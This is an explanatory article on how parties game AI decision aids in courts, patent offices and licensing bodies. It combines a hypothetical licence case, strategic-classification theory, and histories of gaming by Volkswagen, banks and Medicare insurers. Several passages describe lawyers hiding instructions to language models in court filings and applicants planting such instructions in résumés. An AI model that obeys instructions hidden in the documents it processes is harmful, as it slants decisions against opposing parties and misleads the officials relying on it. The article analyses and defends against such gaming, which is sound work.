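# How Adversarial Parties Game AI Decision Aids in Contested Proceedings

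## What AI decision aids do and who has reason to game them

An AI decision aid is software that helps a judge, examiner or official with a case without formally deciding it. Courts, patent offices and licensing agencies use such software to sort, summarize and score filings, look up relevant law and draft rulings, mainly because they have more cases than their staff can read. Most of the text that goes into the software comes from people with a stake in the outcome, such as claimants writing their claims, applicants filling in forms and firms reporting their own test results. Once these people know that software will process their words before a person reads them, some start to tailor their writing to it.

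A contested proceeding here means a process in which a deciding body rules on a claim or application and the parties gain or lose by the result. This is broader than everyday usage because it includes patent applications and licence requests that nobody opposes, as well as lawsuits. Screening aids sort, score or flag cases, while drafting aids summarise, research or write. Many products do both. Most drafting aids now run on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text that reads and writes language. Screening often runs on older and simpler machine learning. A 2025 survey of Brazil's labour courts, on file at the regional court TRT14, counted 26 AI projects, most of them still in development. Of the 26, 14 generated text and 12 did not.

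### One licence application, five points

In a hypothetical case, Ana Prado wants a licence to serve alcohol until two in the morning at a bar she is about to open. The city's licensing office uses an AI aid at every stage where it can. She uploads a form, a floor plan, a noise report and a door security plan.

Routing comes first. The software puts the file in a category, and the category fixes the queue, the official and the depth of the check. The city wrote the categories. Prado controls nearly everything that the software compares with them, from the box she ticks to the phrase she picks for the premises, and "restaurant with a late bar" and "small music venue" may both be fair descriptions of the same room. The US Patent and Trademark Office does this for trademarks with an assistant named Class ACT, which assigns a class to applications that arrive without one. In its announcement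 the office, or USPTO, put the gain at five months of preparation cut to five minutes. (On the patent side, lawyers were wording applications to reach a friendlier examining unit well before any of this.)

The next step is text extraction and summary. One program extracts the text from Prado's files, and an LLM condenses it to a page for the official. Prado controls almost all of this input, including text the official will never notice, because software can extract text that a human reader does not see. ApoIA, a tool for Brazilian courts, works at this step. According to CNJ (2025), a presentation by the National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, ApoIA identifies the main filings by looking for set patterns, then produces summaries, an index and a list of what the party is asking for. A document that fits none of the patterns could drop out before the tool writes any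 summary.

At the scoring point, a model estimates, for example, how likely the bar is to draw complaints, and gives the official a number or a flag. Prado supplies the opening hours, capacity and number of door staff. The inspection history of the address comes from city records, which she cannot edit, and the weight of each item depends on the city's vendor and the past cases it used to train the model. Prado therefore has much less influence over a score that rests on the inspection record than over one that rests on her own form. ApoIA has a similar function, which assesses whether a lawsuit looks like "predatory litigation", the Brazilian term for abusive suits, often filed in bulk.

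For the search point, the aid looks up the ordinance and the office's earlier decisions. The collection belongs to the city, but the aid may take its query directly from Prado's text. If she calls the terrace an outdoor dining area, the search will return different precedents than if she calls it a standing bar.

Finally, an LLM drafts the decision with reasons, and the official edits and signs it. The city controls the template and the instructions. In Brazil's labour courts, the drafting tool Galileu draws on Pangea, a database in which court staff create model texts, according to a course outline from the regional court TRT4 (2025). But the draft also relies on the summary, the score and the precedents. Anything that Prado got past the earlier points therefore appears in the city's own wording, and the official cannot easily tell which sentences came from the applicant's PDF.

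### Whether anyone answers the applicant

So far the official has heard only from Prado. Hers is a one-party proceeding, in which the decider hears only the applicant. If the residents upstairs could file objections and evidence, it would be a two-party proceeding. The difference matters for gaming because an opponent has a motive to open the full file and look for whatever the summary left out.

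The US patent system has both one-party and contested proceedings, and the one-party kind is far more common. An applicant deals with the examiner alone, and an appeal against a rejection is also one-party. A rival can challenge a patent before the patent office's own tribunal only after the office grants it. In fiscal year 2025, the office received about 475,000 new applications and a little over 1,400 petitions for such challenges, or roughly one petition for every 340 applications, according to *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (Squires, 2026), the office director's testimony to Congress.

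A lawsuit has a defendant, which may make courts safer, but the judge hears only one side when the defendant fails to appear. Opponents also use AI, so a claimant may try to trick the other side's software instead of the court's.

### How a summary moves a result

A drafting aid influences which documents an official reads, even if it only summarises, as officials often point out in its defence. Suppose the official has forty minutes for Prado's ninety-page file. She reads the one-page summary and uses it to choose which annexes to open. If the summary leaves out that the consultant measured the noise with the terrace doors shut, she has no reason to open the noise report, and the licence goes through without her considering that fact. The summary is also an input to the score, the search and the draft.

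Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, traced this mechanism through policing in England and Wales. They list 15 tasks that police could hand to LLM tools, 17 risks, and 42 examples of how an error could make a case go forward when it should stop, or stop when it should go forward. In one example, a tool adds content to a witness statement, which makes a weak case look strong enough to charge. In another, the tool adds content to a statement in a strong case, and the witness loses credibility when the defence spots the addition. These are reasoned scenarios about accidental errors, and they do not show how often such errors happen. A party who could produce the same omission or addition on purpose would get the same effect.

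A summary matters more when the decider has less time. In the record of the same hearing, the House Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (2026), the subcommittee's chair, Darrell Issa, said that examiners have 17 to 18 hours per application, that nobody gets a thousand-claim application right in that time, and that AI is making applications longer. (A claim is a numbered sentence that marks out what the patent would cover.) Nearly 50 examiners told GAO (2025), the audit office of Congress, in focus groups that they put output ahead of quality.

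Parties respond to that pressure, but those who file often, and those who sell services to occasional filers, have the most reason to game an aid. Prado will apply once. She probably does not know which software the city bought, and learning how it behaves would take more effort than a single application justifies. A chain that files two hundred licence applications a year can try two wordings, compare the results and keep the better one. So can a law firm with thousands of similar claims, or a consultant who sells templates to people like Prado.

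### Tools in use in 2026

Marques explains in *Prompt injection* that TRT4 developed Galileu and the Superior Council of Labour Justice then extended it nationwide. The tool sorts incoming cases, organises the documents, classifies topics and writes preliminary drafts. Human review is formally required. A TRT4 course teaches appeal judges and their staff to use Galileu for draft rulings, and covers validation, human review and the tool's limits.

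The São Paulo state court launched an AI programme on 20 May 2026 under the slogan "Judge Faster, Judge More, Judge Better". Legal Netlink Alliance's *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026) lists its tools, among them Transcreve for transcription, Apoia, a generator of headnotes (short abstracts at the top of a ruling) and Jurisprudência GPT for case law. All require human review, and the court forbids AI to make judicial decisions. The programme follows Resolution 615/2025 of the National Council of Justice, the national rule on AI in the courts.

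How carefully courts review AI output varies. Roberto Corcioli Filho, a civil judge in São Paulo, told Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, that he moved to his present court only because he was willing to work with AI, given the absurd volume and repetition of the cases. He rejects blind delegation and keeps telling his staff to check everything. But in September 2026 a court in Santa Catarina issued an order with the instructions to the AI still in the text, as *Despacho em SC usa IA com comandos antes de decisão judicial* (O Tempo, 2026) reported. Whoever signed the order had not read it closely, and a reviewer who misses a stray prompt in the court's own document is unlikely to catch a subtle slant in a summary.

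According to Squires, US patent examiners have had to run an AI search on every application since July 2025. The main tool, Similarity Search, dates from 2022 and compares an application's text with earlier patent documents, so examiners don't have to guess keywords. A pilot named ASAP! also sent applicants a ranked list of up to ten earlier documents before examination began. The pilot's search used the applicant's own description, claims and abstract, along with the application's classification code. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* reported only 169 petitions and 76 acceptances for 3,200 places by mid-April 2026. The office then extended the pilot to 1 June.

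Examiners remain responsible for the result. They treat the ASAP! list like any other documents in the search file, and examining attorneys check what Class ACT produces before it takes effect. But the office is moving from search towards summary and drafting. SCOUT lets an examiner pick an LLM from a menu and have it summarise an application, according to Osha Bergman Watanabe & Burton's *AI Use at the USPTO*. The law firm Snell & Wilmer reports plans for tools that would match each claim to passages in earlier documents and draft the reasons for calling a claim obvious. *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (Graham, 2026) reports that Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, said in October 2026 that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps) could help cut review to one year. In February the average application waited 22 months for its first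 response.

### Improvement, advocacy and gaming

Prado can respond to the city's aid in ways that nobody should mind. She can soundproof the back wall, which improves the merits of her case because the bar is quieter, and any decider, human or machine, ought to rate it higher. She can also put the noise report at the front, write in plain sentences, and replace a blurry scan with a file that software can process. These changes to the presentation are honest advocacy because they help the decider see the case as it is, even if she uses an LLM to tidy the prose.

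Gaming an aid means changing its input to get a better result without changing the merits of the case. White text on a white page is a crude example. A party who has heard that the score jumps at 100 also games the aid, and lies, if she reports a capacity of 99 for a room that holds 130.

One rough way to tell gaming from advocacy is to ask whether the change would still help if a careful official with plenty of time read the whole file. Soundproofing would still help, and so would clear writing if the case is good, but hidden text would hurt the party's case.

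The test is harder to apply to a practice that examiners described in the GAO focus groups. According to Patent Progress (2025), a patent-policy site, they said many applicants open with claims "so broad they obscure the purported invention", then file long and complicated amendments that examiners have even less time to review. The applicants hide no text and tell no lies. Patent law lets them ask for a lot and negotiate down, and a patent lawyer would probably call this ordinary practice. But by the examiners' account, it works because examiners are short of time, and it would gain applicants little if they weren't. That puts it closer to gaming than most lawyers would like, although this is only the examiners' side. The tactic is older than the AI tools and first worked on tired humans, but the vague wording now goes into the search software as well.

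### The document, the argument and the data

Parties can game an AI decision aid through three channels. One is the document itself, which can contain something that software extracts but a person does not see, often an instruction to the LLM. *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026) reported in November that Brazil's Superior Court of Justice had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings. Judges have begun to fine lawyers for this. In principle, comparing the extracted text with the visible page exposes the hidden content.

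The same comparison turns up nothing when a party games the tool through its argument or reported facts, because the official sees exactly what the software processed. The party has chosen phrasing that the model scores favourably, or nudged a self-reported figure across a threshold.

The data channel is the material a model learned from or searches, and a party can use it without putting anything odd in any single file. In litigation, lawyers label the documents that train software to find relevant ones. According to the law firm Vorys, the patent office trains its search tool on public patent data, classifications and citations, and leaves out the names of applicants, inventors and owners to reduce bias. But applicants still wrote the patents the tool learns from. Prado could do little through this channel with her one application, but the chain with two hundred a year could do more, because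 each licence it wins goes into the collection that the city's software will search for precedents next time.

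## A model of how parties respond to a decision rule

Whether a party games a decision aid depends on how much it values approval and what it would have to give up to change its features, the facts about its case that the rule takes into account. Strategic classification, the branch of machine learning theory that studies decision rules whose subjects change their features in response, models this choice as a game simple enough to work through by hand. The game suits scores and forms but fits legal argument much less well, though it still helps explain why a stricter rule can be bad for honest people.

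### The office moves first

The standard version comes from Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*. They call the two players Jury and Contestant. In Ana Prado's case, Jury is the licensing office. It moves first and publishes a rule f, which gives an answer, approve or refuse, for every possible application x. Prado knows the rule. She can send in her application as it stands, or turn it into a different one, x′, and pay a manipulation cost c(x, x′). The cost is whatever she gives up in money, effort or risk, such as a consultant's fee or the chance of a fine. She picks the x′ with the highest value of

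f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where f(x′) is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. This choice is her best response. If the office would approve her anyway, she changes nothing, and she never pays more than approval is worth. (Hardt and colleagues score refusal as −1, which makes approval worth 2, but only the scale differs.)

The office wants its decisions to match the merits of the original applications, but it sees only the altered ones. It therefore has to work out how everyone would respond to each rule it might publish, then choose the rule that is most accurate after those responses. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other reacts.

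Hardt and colleagues use school admissions as an example. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so the number of books is a useful predictor. Once a school announces that it considers this number in admissions, parents can buy books that nobody will read.

### Two cut-offs

Suppose the licensing office scores every bar's application from 0 to 100, and the applicants' true scores are spread evenly over that range. Bars with a true score of 50 or more deserve a licence. Approval is worth 1, and each point an applicant adds to its score costs 0.05. Adding 20 points therefore costs as much as the licence is worth, so no applicant adds more than that.

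If the office ignores gaming and approves everyone who shows a score of at least 50, then every applicant whose true score is between 30 and 50 raises their displayed score to 50 and is approved. An applicant at 45, for example, spends 0.25 to get a licence worth 1. As a result, a fifth of all applicants receive licences they should not have.

Now the office moves the cut-off to 70. An applicant with a true score of 50 can just reach it, while one at 49 would have to pay 1.05 and gives up. The office approves exactly the deserving applicants, so its accuracy is perfect. But deserving applicants with true scores from 50 up to 70 have to pay to raise their scores. Someone at 51 pays 0.95, someone at 69 pays 0.05, and the average is 0.5. This spending doesn't benefit the city, because the office already knows that an applicant who scores 70 may have a true score of 50.

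The perfect result also depends on everyone gaming the rule. An owner with a true score of 60 who fills in the form truthfully gets a refusal. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) raises this objection about spam filters, where the most accurate filter may work only if legitimate senders disguise their emails too. The paper prefers a model in which only spammers respond to the rule. That is fair for email, but in licensing, deserving applicants hire consultants too.

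### Why the type of cost matters

The best rule was easy to find because each applicant had only one number. Real files have many features. Hardt and colleagues show that the problem stays manageable if the cost is separable, which means that it has the form

c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}

The party pays a price for its final file minus a credit for its original file, or nothing if the credit exceeds the price. For example, a family that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for the extra 50.

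Under any rule, however complicated, a gaming party would choose the cheapest approved file. That file is the same for every party, because a party's starting credit does not depend on which file it chooses. Only the cost of that file therefore determines who gets approved. The office can replace the complicated rule with a simple one that approves every file costing at least that much, and the same parties will get through. It then only has to choose a cut-off on the cost scale, which it can do by trying the cut-offs that its past cases suggest and keeping the one that produces the fewest errors.

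One consequence is that when faking each feature costs a fixed amount per unit, the office can do as well as possible by weighting features according to that cost, even if a feature that costs less to fake predicts trouble better. If Prado can misreport her bar's capacity at no cost, capacity should get no weight. The method comes close to the best accuracy that any published rule could reach against gaming parties, but that accuracy may be poor. If capacity were the only feature that predicted complaints, the office could do no better than approve everyone or refuse everyone.

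Hardt and colleagues prove that, for costs in general, getting within a small margin of the best rule is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. This holds even if the costs behave like distances on a map and the office knows the merits of every applicant in a finite population. The margin shrinks as the population grows, and the proof concerns the worst case, so an ordinary licensing office may still find a decent rule.

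In an intermediate case, parties have several separate ways to game the rule and use whichever is easiest. The office then needs a cut-off for each way, and the number of possible combinations grows rapidly. With 1,000 past cases and three ways to game, the office has about a billion combinations to check.

The method can work on real data without very good cost estimates. Hardt and colleagues tested it on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a cost function they knew to be rough. The method beat a standard classifier even when the spammers gamed only a little.

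### What the deserving pay

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, object that this whole line of work looks at the problem from the institution's side. They measure the other side with the social burden, the average cost that a qualified person would have to bear to be approved:

B(f) = average over qualified people of the cheapest c(x, x′) for which f approves x′

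The social burden is the average burden across all qualified people, including those who bear none. With the cut-off at 70, applicants between 50 and 70 bear an average burden of 0.5 and make up two fifths of qualified people, so the social burden is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

Milli and colleagues prove that if an institution makes its rule more accurate than the rule it would have used without gaming, the social burden must rise. Their proof assumes that looking more deserving takes effort and looking less deserving takes none. In the example, raising the cut-off from 50 to 60 halves the office's errors, from 20% of applicants to 10%, and creates a burden of 0.05. Raising it again to 70 removes the remaining errors but adds another 0.15, three times the burden for the same reduction in errors.

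So an office might reasonably stop at 60 or 65, and Milli and colleagues argue that the right point depends on the setting. A disaster relief agency should worry about burden, because the people who qualify for aid are the least able to spend money on looking needy. But its budget is limited, and every false claim uses up some of it.

### When gaming costs some people more

The example so far assumes that everyone spends the same amount per point, which is unlikely. The chain that files two hundred licence applications a year can reuse its templates, while Prado has to start from nothing. Suppose that half the applications come from chains, which spend 0.05 a point, and half from single owners, who spend 0.10. Both groups have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Single owners will add at most 10 points.

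| Cut-off | Errors among chains | Burden on deserving chains | Errors among single owners | Burden on deserving single owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 to 50 wrongly approved | 0 | 40 to 50 wrongly approved | 0 |
| 60 | 40 to 50 wrongly approved | 0.05 | none | 0.10 |
| 70 | none | 0.20 | 50 to 60 wrongly refused | 0.40 |

Suppose Prado's true score is 55. At a cut-off of 70, she would have to pay 1.50 for the 15 points she lacks, so she gives up, while a chain with a bar of the same quality pays 0.75 and opens it. (The burden of 0.40 includes the full price for owners like Prado, even though they decide not to pay it.) At a cut-off of 60, she pays 0.50 and gets her licence, but a chain can also get a licence for a bar with a true score of 42.

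Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove that this pattern is general. No matter how the office weighs the two kinds of error, its best single cut-off lies between the right cut-off for the group that finds gaming harder and the right one for the group that finds it easier. In that range, its only errors are approving undeserving members of the group that games more easily and refusing deserving members of the other.

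In the example, every cut-off between 60 and 70 gives the same error rate, 5% of all applications, because each extra point keeps out as many deserving owners as undeserving chains. But the burden is much lower at 60. The error rates are equal only because each point costs the same. Hu and colleagues show that if points get more expensive further up the scale, the strict end of the range is the most accurate.

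Separate cut-offs, 70 for chains and 60 for single owners, would remove all the errors. Hu and colleagues rule this out because the groups they consider often differ by a legally protected trait such as race. A licensing office could probably treat chains differently, but then a chain would have a reason to file through two hundred small companies to get the lower cut-off.

Subsidies can also leave applicants worse off. Suppose the cut-off is 60 and the office pays half of single owners' costs, which brings them down to 0.05 a point. Now both groups can climb 20 points, and a cut-off of 70 sorts everyone perfectly, so the office switches to 70. An owner at 55 used to pay 0.50 and now pays 0.75. An owner at 65 used to pay nothing and now pays 0.25. The same owners get licences as before, and none of them pays less. The chains are worse off as well. Only the office gains, because it makes fewer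 mistakes. Hu and colleagues prove that such cases exist, including ones where the subsidised group loses. A free LLM that drafts applications for anyone might have the same effect as this subsidy if deciders respond by raising the cut-off.

Even if costs were equal, a decision rule could burden one group more, because equally deserving people in that group can have lower scores. Milli and colleagues found in 301,536 US credit scores that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. When they raised the cut-off, the difference in burden between the groups grew at every price per point they assumed. The scores and repayments are real data, but the price of a point is a guess, so we can't tell from the study how large the difference is in practice.

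### Rules that reward real improvement

The changes considered so far raise a party's score without any real improvement, but soundproofing the back wall would earn Prado points for a real one. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) models real improvement by assuming that a party who moves to a region where past parties did well will tend to do well too, and that raising a relevant feature never lowers a party's chances of deserving approval. Both assumptions are reasonable for soundproofing. The first fails for the attic full of books, because owning books goes along with good grades but buying them does not produce good grades. An office that wants to reward improvement needs to know which features cause good results, and its past cases may only show which ones accompany them.

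The office sees only the final score, and soundproofing raises it exactly as much as a flattering noise report does, so a rational applicant buys the report if it is cheaper. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds a similar pattern among applicants who cannot be sure of the outcome. Some choose improvement when it is cheap, but when it is very expensive, all those who act choose gaming.

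Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, look for a solution in repeated testing. In their model, a party faces a series of tests that get harder and offer larger rewards, and it can move up or down a level each time. Real improvement carries over to the next test with some decay, while gaming takes new effort every time.

A simplified version shows why this helps. Suppose a bar needs 10 extra points at each yearly renewal. Faking a point costs 0.05 and earning one costs 0.10, but 80% of real improvements carry over to the next year. Faking costs 0.50 every year, or 2.50 over five years. Earning costs 1.00 in the first year and 0.20 a year after that, or 1.80 in total. Earning is cheaper over five years, but an owner who thinks only about this year still fakes the points.

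Huang and colleagues show that when thresholds rise in small steps, a party who never games can do better in the long run than one who never improves, even though gaming takes less effort per point. With badly chosen thresholds, the party who never improves does better, and completely unqualified parties reach the high levels. These results apply only to proceedings that repeat, such as licence renewals and factory inspections, whereas an asylum seeker normally hopes to apply only once.

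### Unknown costs and repeated adaptation

The office in the example knows that a point costs 0.05, but a real office would have to guess. If it sets the cut-off at 70 and a point actually costs 0.10, it refuses every deserving applicant between 50 and 60.

In Dong and colleagues' model, the office learns as it goes. Applicants arrive one at a time, each with a private cost. The office sees only the altered file, never the original features, and later learns whether the applicant was really qualified. Under certain conditions on the shape of the costs, its average error comes close to that of the best fixed rule, even after accounting for how people would have responded to that rule. The model's weak point is its assumption that the office learns whether every applicant was qualified. A licensing office finds out whether the bars it approved drew complaints, but it never learns what the refused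 ones would have done.

Costs also change. *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets* (2025) treats them as prices. The rule creates demand for certain features, and sellers compete to supply them. So if the city gives a lot of weight to noise reports, consultants will soon sell them at prices that depend on the rule. In *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026), Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh add a delay, so that this year's rule affects next year's costs in ways the decider can only partly predict. Their example is US colleges that stopped requiring test scores during the pandemic. Demand for test tutoring fell, and families spent more on essay coaches and extracurricular activities. In experiments partly based on admissions data, a rule that anticipated such shifts did worse in the first round but better overall, in part because it made later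 gaming more expensive.

Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, drop prices and simply list which files a party can turn into which others. A classic learning method keeps a set of candidate rules, goes with the majority and throws out the candidates that were wrong. Without gaming it makes few mistakes, because each one removes at least half the candidates. With gaming it can be wrong in every round. Ahmadi and colleagues have a better method, but they also prove that for any method without randomness, the worst-case number of mistakes grows with the number of files a party can switch to. For a form with five tick-boxes that is bearable. (Randomised and unpublished rules change the picture.)

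Parties also take time to learn. Milli and colleagues mention romance authors who swapped tips in private chat groups on gaming Amazon's book recommendations, and suggest that an institution could raise its cut-off gradually as the knowledge spreads.

### People who respond badly

People may fail to find their best response to a decision rule even when they know the rule exactly. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 online participants to advise a relative on preparing a college application. Each participant had ten hours to divide between parts of the application, such as the résumé and the cover letter, and saw exactly how much weight an AI system gave to each part. With two parts of similar weight, 21 of 27 people found the best way to divide the time. With four parts of unequal weight, 1 of 24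 did. Most spent too little on the part that mattered most, and 18 put time into the part where any time was wasted. The stakes were low and the participants weren't professionals, so a specialist law firm would presumably do better. But the participants also knew the exact weights, which Prado never would.

Ebrahimi and colleagues show that a decider doesn't always benefit when people are bad at gaming a decision rule. Some of those who misjudge the rule are deserving applicants who stop just short of the cut-off, and others are undeserving applicants who overshoot it.

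*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes two resulting failures. In over-defence, the decider raises the bar against gaming that never happens and refuses good applicants. In under-defence, parties go further than the decider expected and get past the rule. Lv and colleagues trained a classifier to expect rational parties and tested it on simulated ones. On Adult, a standard dataset of US census records, its accuracy was 78.5% against rational parties and 72.4% against parties with psychological biases, such as fearing losses more than they valued gains. A classifier designed for those biases reached 81.5% against biased parties, but only 75.3% against rational ones. The simulated biases and the second classifier are based on the same psychological theory, which gives the classifier an advantage it may not have with real applicants.

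Suppose that, in the licence example, some applicants respond perfectly, the rest don't respond at all, and both kinds are spread evenly over the scores. If half respond, every cut-off from 50 to 70 gives the same 10% error rate. The office should stay at 50 and accept the gaming if fewer than half respond, and move to 70 if more than half do. An office therefore needs to know how common gaming is before it tightens its rule.

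### Where text and lawyers break the model

The model needs a cost for every change. For a score, this is a cost per point, but there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two versions of a legal brief thousands of words long. Swapping one phrase for another takes a lawyer no effort, and whether the swap matters depends on the LLM that reads the brief. The number of possible versions is also practically endless, so an error bound that grows with that number is not useful.

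LLMs further reduce the cost of rewriting. In the example, if a point costs 0.02 instead of 0.05, applicants can raise their scores by up to 50 points. The office then has to set the cut-off at 100 to keep out the undeserving, and the social burden rises from 0.2 to 0.5 because every deserving applicant now has to raise their score. If a point costs less than 0.02, no cut-off on the scale separates the deserving from the rest.

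But easier writing isn't all bad. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) cites evidence that AI help can make cover letters less informative about the people who send them, but also a finding by Wiles and colleagues that simpler writing software got more people hired by making their résumés clearer. The basic model can't represent the second effect, because it treats the original file as true and every change as a distortion. A good lawyer may raise a messy file's score from 40 to the 60 the client deserves.

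The model also assumes that each case has a right answer, and that the decider has seen enough past cases with known right answers to learn from. In many lawsuits, the ruling is the only official judgment of who was right. A court that trains an aid on its old rulings can measure whether the aid agrees with earlier judges, but not whether the aid or the judges were right.

The model also assumes a published rule, but an LLM that summarises files has a rule only in the sense that it produces some output for every input, and neither Prado nor the office could write it down. Parties will still try to improve their chances, as *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out for hidden rules in general, but they will have to do it by trial and error.

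The model assumes that whoever bears the cost of a trick also gets the benefit, but a lawyer who hides text in a filing risks a fine, while the client wins or loses the case. A lawyer whose fee depends on winning has more to gain, but also has a reputation with judges to lose. A client who pays by the hour may never know what the lawyer did. Lawyers can also spread the cost of a trick over several cases, which a formula for one party and one file leaves out. They also have a duty to present their client's case as well as they honestly can, so some of the behaviour that the model treats as a nuisance is part of their job.

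Finally, in the basic game, parties face the decider one at a time. *Strategic Classification With Externalities* (2024) notes that most of the literature ignores how one party's move affects the others. In hiring, for example, *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) found that applicants gained less from planting instructions to the LLM as more of them did it, until the gain was close to zero. The effect is more direct in a two-party proceeding, because each side can answer the other's argument, change its own, or show the judge what the other did.

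## How regulated firms and patent applicants have gamed tests and scores

If the model is roughly right, gaming should turn up wherever a party knows the rule, can easily change its appearance and has a lot at stake. Regulated firms have been in that position for decades, so their history is a fair test of the prediction. The best-documented cases come from car emissions, bank capital, health insurance, company reports and patents. They are good evidence about what parties do when a rule rewards appearances, but much weaker evidence about how current AI tools fail, because most of them did not involve LLMs.

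### Volkswagen's test mode

A carmaker cannot sell a new model in the US until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies that it meets the emissions limits. For diesel cars, the difficult limit to meet was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. The agency measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and a driver following a fixed schedule of speeds. The schedule was public because manufacturers needed it to run the test themselves.

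Volkswagen wrote software that detected emissions tests. According to the EPA's notice of violation of 18 September 2015, the software tracked steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The steering wheel was a useful signal because it need not turn when a car is tested on rollers. When the readings matched the test, the exhaust treatment ran at full strength. On the road the software turned it down, and emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level, depending on the type of driving. The notice covered about 482,000 cars in the US, and Volkswagen later admitted that some 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

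In the model's terms, the manipulation cost was the one-time cost of writing the software, whereas real compliance would have added fuel, hardware or wear costs to every car.

Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests was discovered partly by luck. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure how clean three modern diesel cars were on American roads, using portable equipment. In 2014 the engineers reported that a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and a Volkswagen Passat by 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars, but when California's regulator retested them, their emissions were still too high. The company confessed only after regulators refused to certify its 2016 diesels.

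Volkswagen agreed to a settlement of up to $14.7 billion in 2016, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty and accepted another $4.3 billion in penalties. Regulators also changed how they test cars. A week after sending Volkswagen its notice of violation, the EPA told all manufacturers that it might test any car under any conditions a driver could reasonably meet in normal use. The European Union began to require road tests for new models in 2017. Manufacturers can still learn the emissions limit, but they can less easily program a car to recognise when it is being tested.

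### Banks that graded their own loans

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that the owners absorb losses before depositors do. Capital is expensive, so banks prefer to hold less of it. Under the first international agreement on bank capital, Basel I, most company loans needed the same share of capital, however safe the borrower. Its successor, Basel II, tied the share to risk and let banks estimate that risk with their own models, once a supervisor had approved them.

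The most important estimate is the probability that a borrower will default within a year. For a €1 million loan to a company whose true probability is 2%, the Basel formula with standard assumptions requires the bank to hold about €92,000 of capital. If the bank's model estimates 1%, the requirement falls to about €74,000. A supervisor can't tell from a single loan which number was right, because a borrower with a 2% chance of default will usually repay.

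The difference does show up over thousands of loans. Germany introduced the new system in 2007, and its supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so a bank could have some loans under its own model while others waited for approval. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used loan records from the German central bank to compare the two groups. The models predicted default rates that were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a US think tank, they report that loans under the models had lower stated risk but higher actual default and loss rates in every year to 2012.

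The study also compares loans to the same firm in the same year, in case the banks moved unusual loans to the new system first. A firm is equally likely to go bankrupt whichever formula its lenders use, but the banks reported lower risk on the loans assessed with the models. They also charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk they were leaving out of their reports.

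*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022), the published version of the study, found more underreporting at banks that gained more from it. This is strong evidence of an incentive at work, because if the first models were bad only because default is hard to model, they should err in both directions, and about as much at banks with little to gain. It doesn't show that anyone lied. Building a model involves many choices, such as which years of data to include, and a bank could make each one in a defensible way and still lean towards lower estimates of risk.

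The rule also favoured larger banks, because compliance was so costly that only they adopted the models. Their capital charges fell, and they increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept the traditional method. As with the chains and single owners in the licence example, the parties who could afford to respond to the rule took business from those who couldn't.

Supervisors had approved every model, and it took economists with access to the loan records to measure the bias. The economists recommend simpler and more transparent rules. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the international standards, kept the models but added a floor: a bank's total risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital it must hold, may not fall below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. The EU began phasing in the floor in 2025. The floor doesn't make banks estimate more honestly,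 but it limits what they can gain from low estimates, because once a bank reaches the floor, lowering its estimates further doesn't reduce its required capital.

### Medicare Advantage and the recorded diagnosis

Medicare is the US public health insurance for older people and some people with disabilities. More than half of those eligible now choose Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer receives a fixed payment for each member and covers that member's care. Sicker people cost more, so the payment rises with a risk score based on the diagnoses in the member's record. The formula is public, and the insurers submit the diagnoses.

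An insurer can raise its income by recording more diagnoses for the same people. It can encourage doctors to write down every condition, or have its staff search old charts for conditions that nobody billed for. Many of the added diagnoses are correct, but others have no support in the patient's chart. Part of the gap in recorded diagnoses comes from incomplete records in traditional Medicare, where doctors mostly earn a fee per service and have less reason to list every condition.

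The newest official estimate is in MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payments. It projects that risk scores in 2026 will be about 10% higher than the same people would have in traditional Medicare. The law requires the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme, to cut all Medicare Advantage scores by at least 5.9% to compensate. CMS may cut more but never has. After the cut, scores remain about 4% too high, which costs $22 billion, or roughly $600 per member. (MedPAC's better-known figure, $76 billion in extra payments, consists largely of a separate effect. People who cost less than their scores predict tend to choose Medicare Advantage.)

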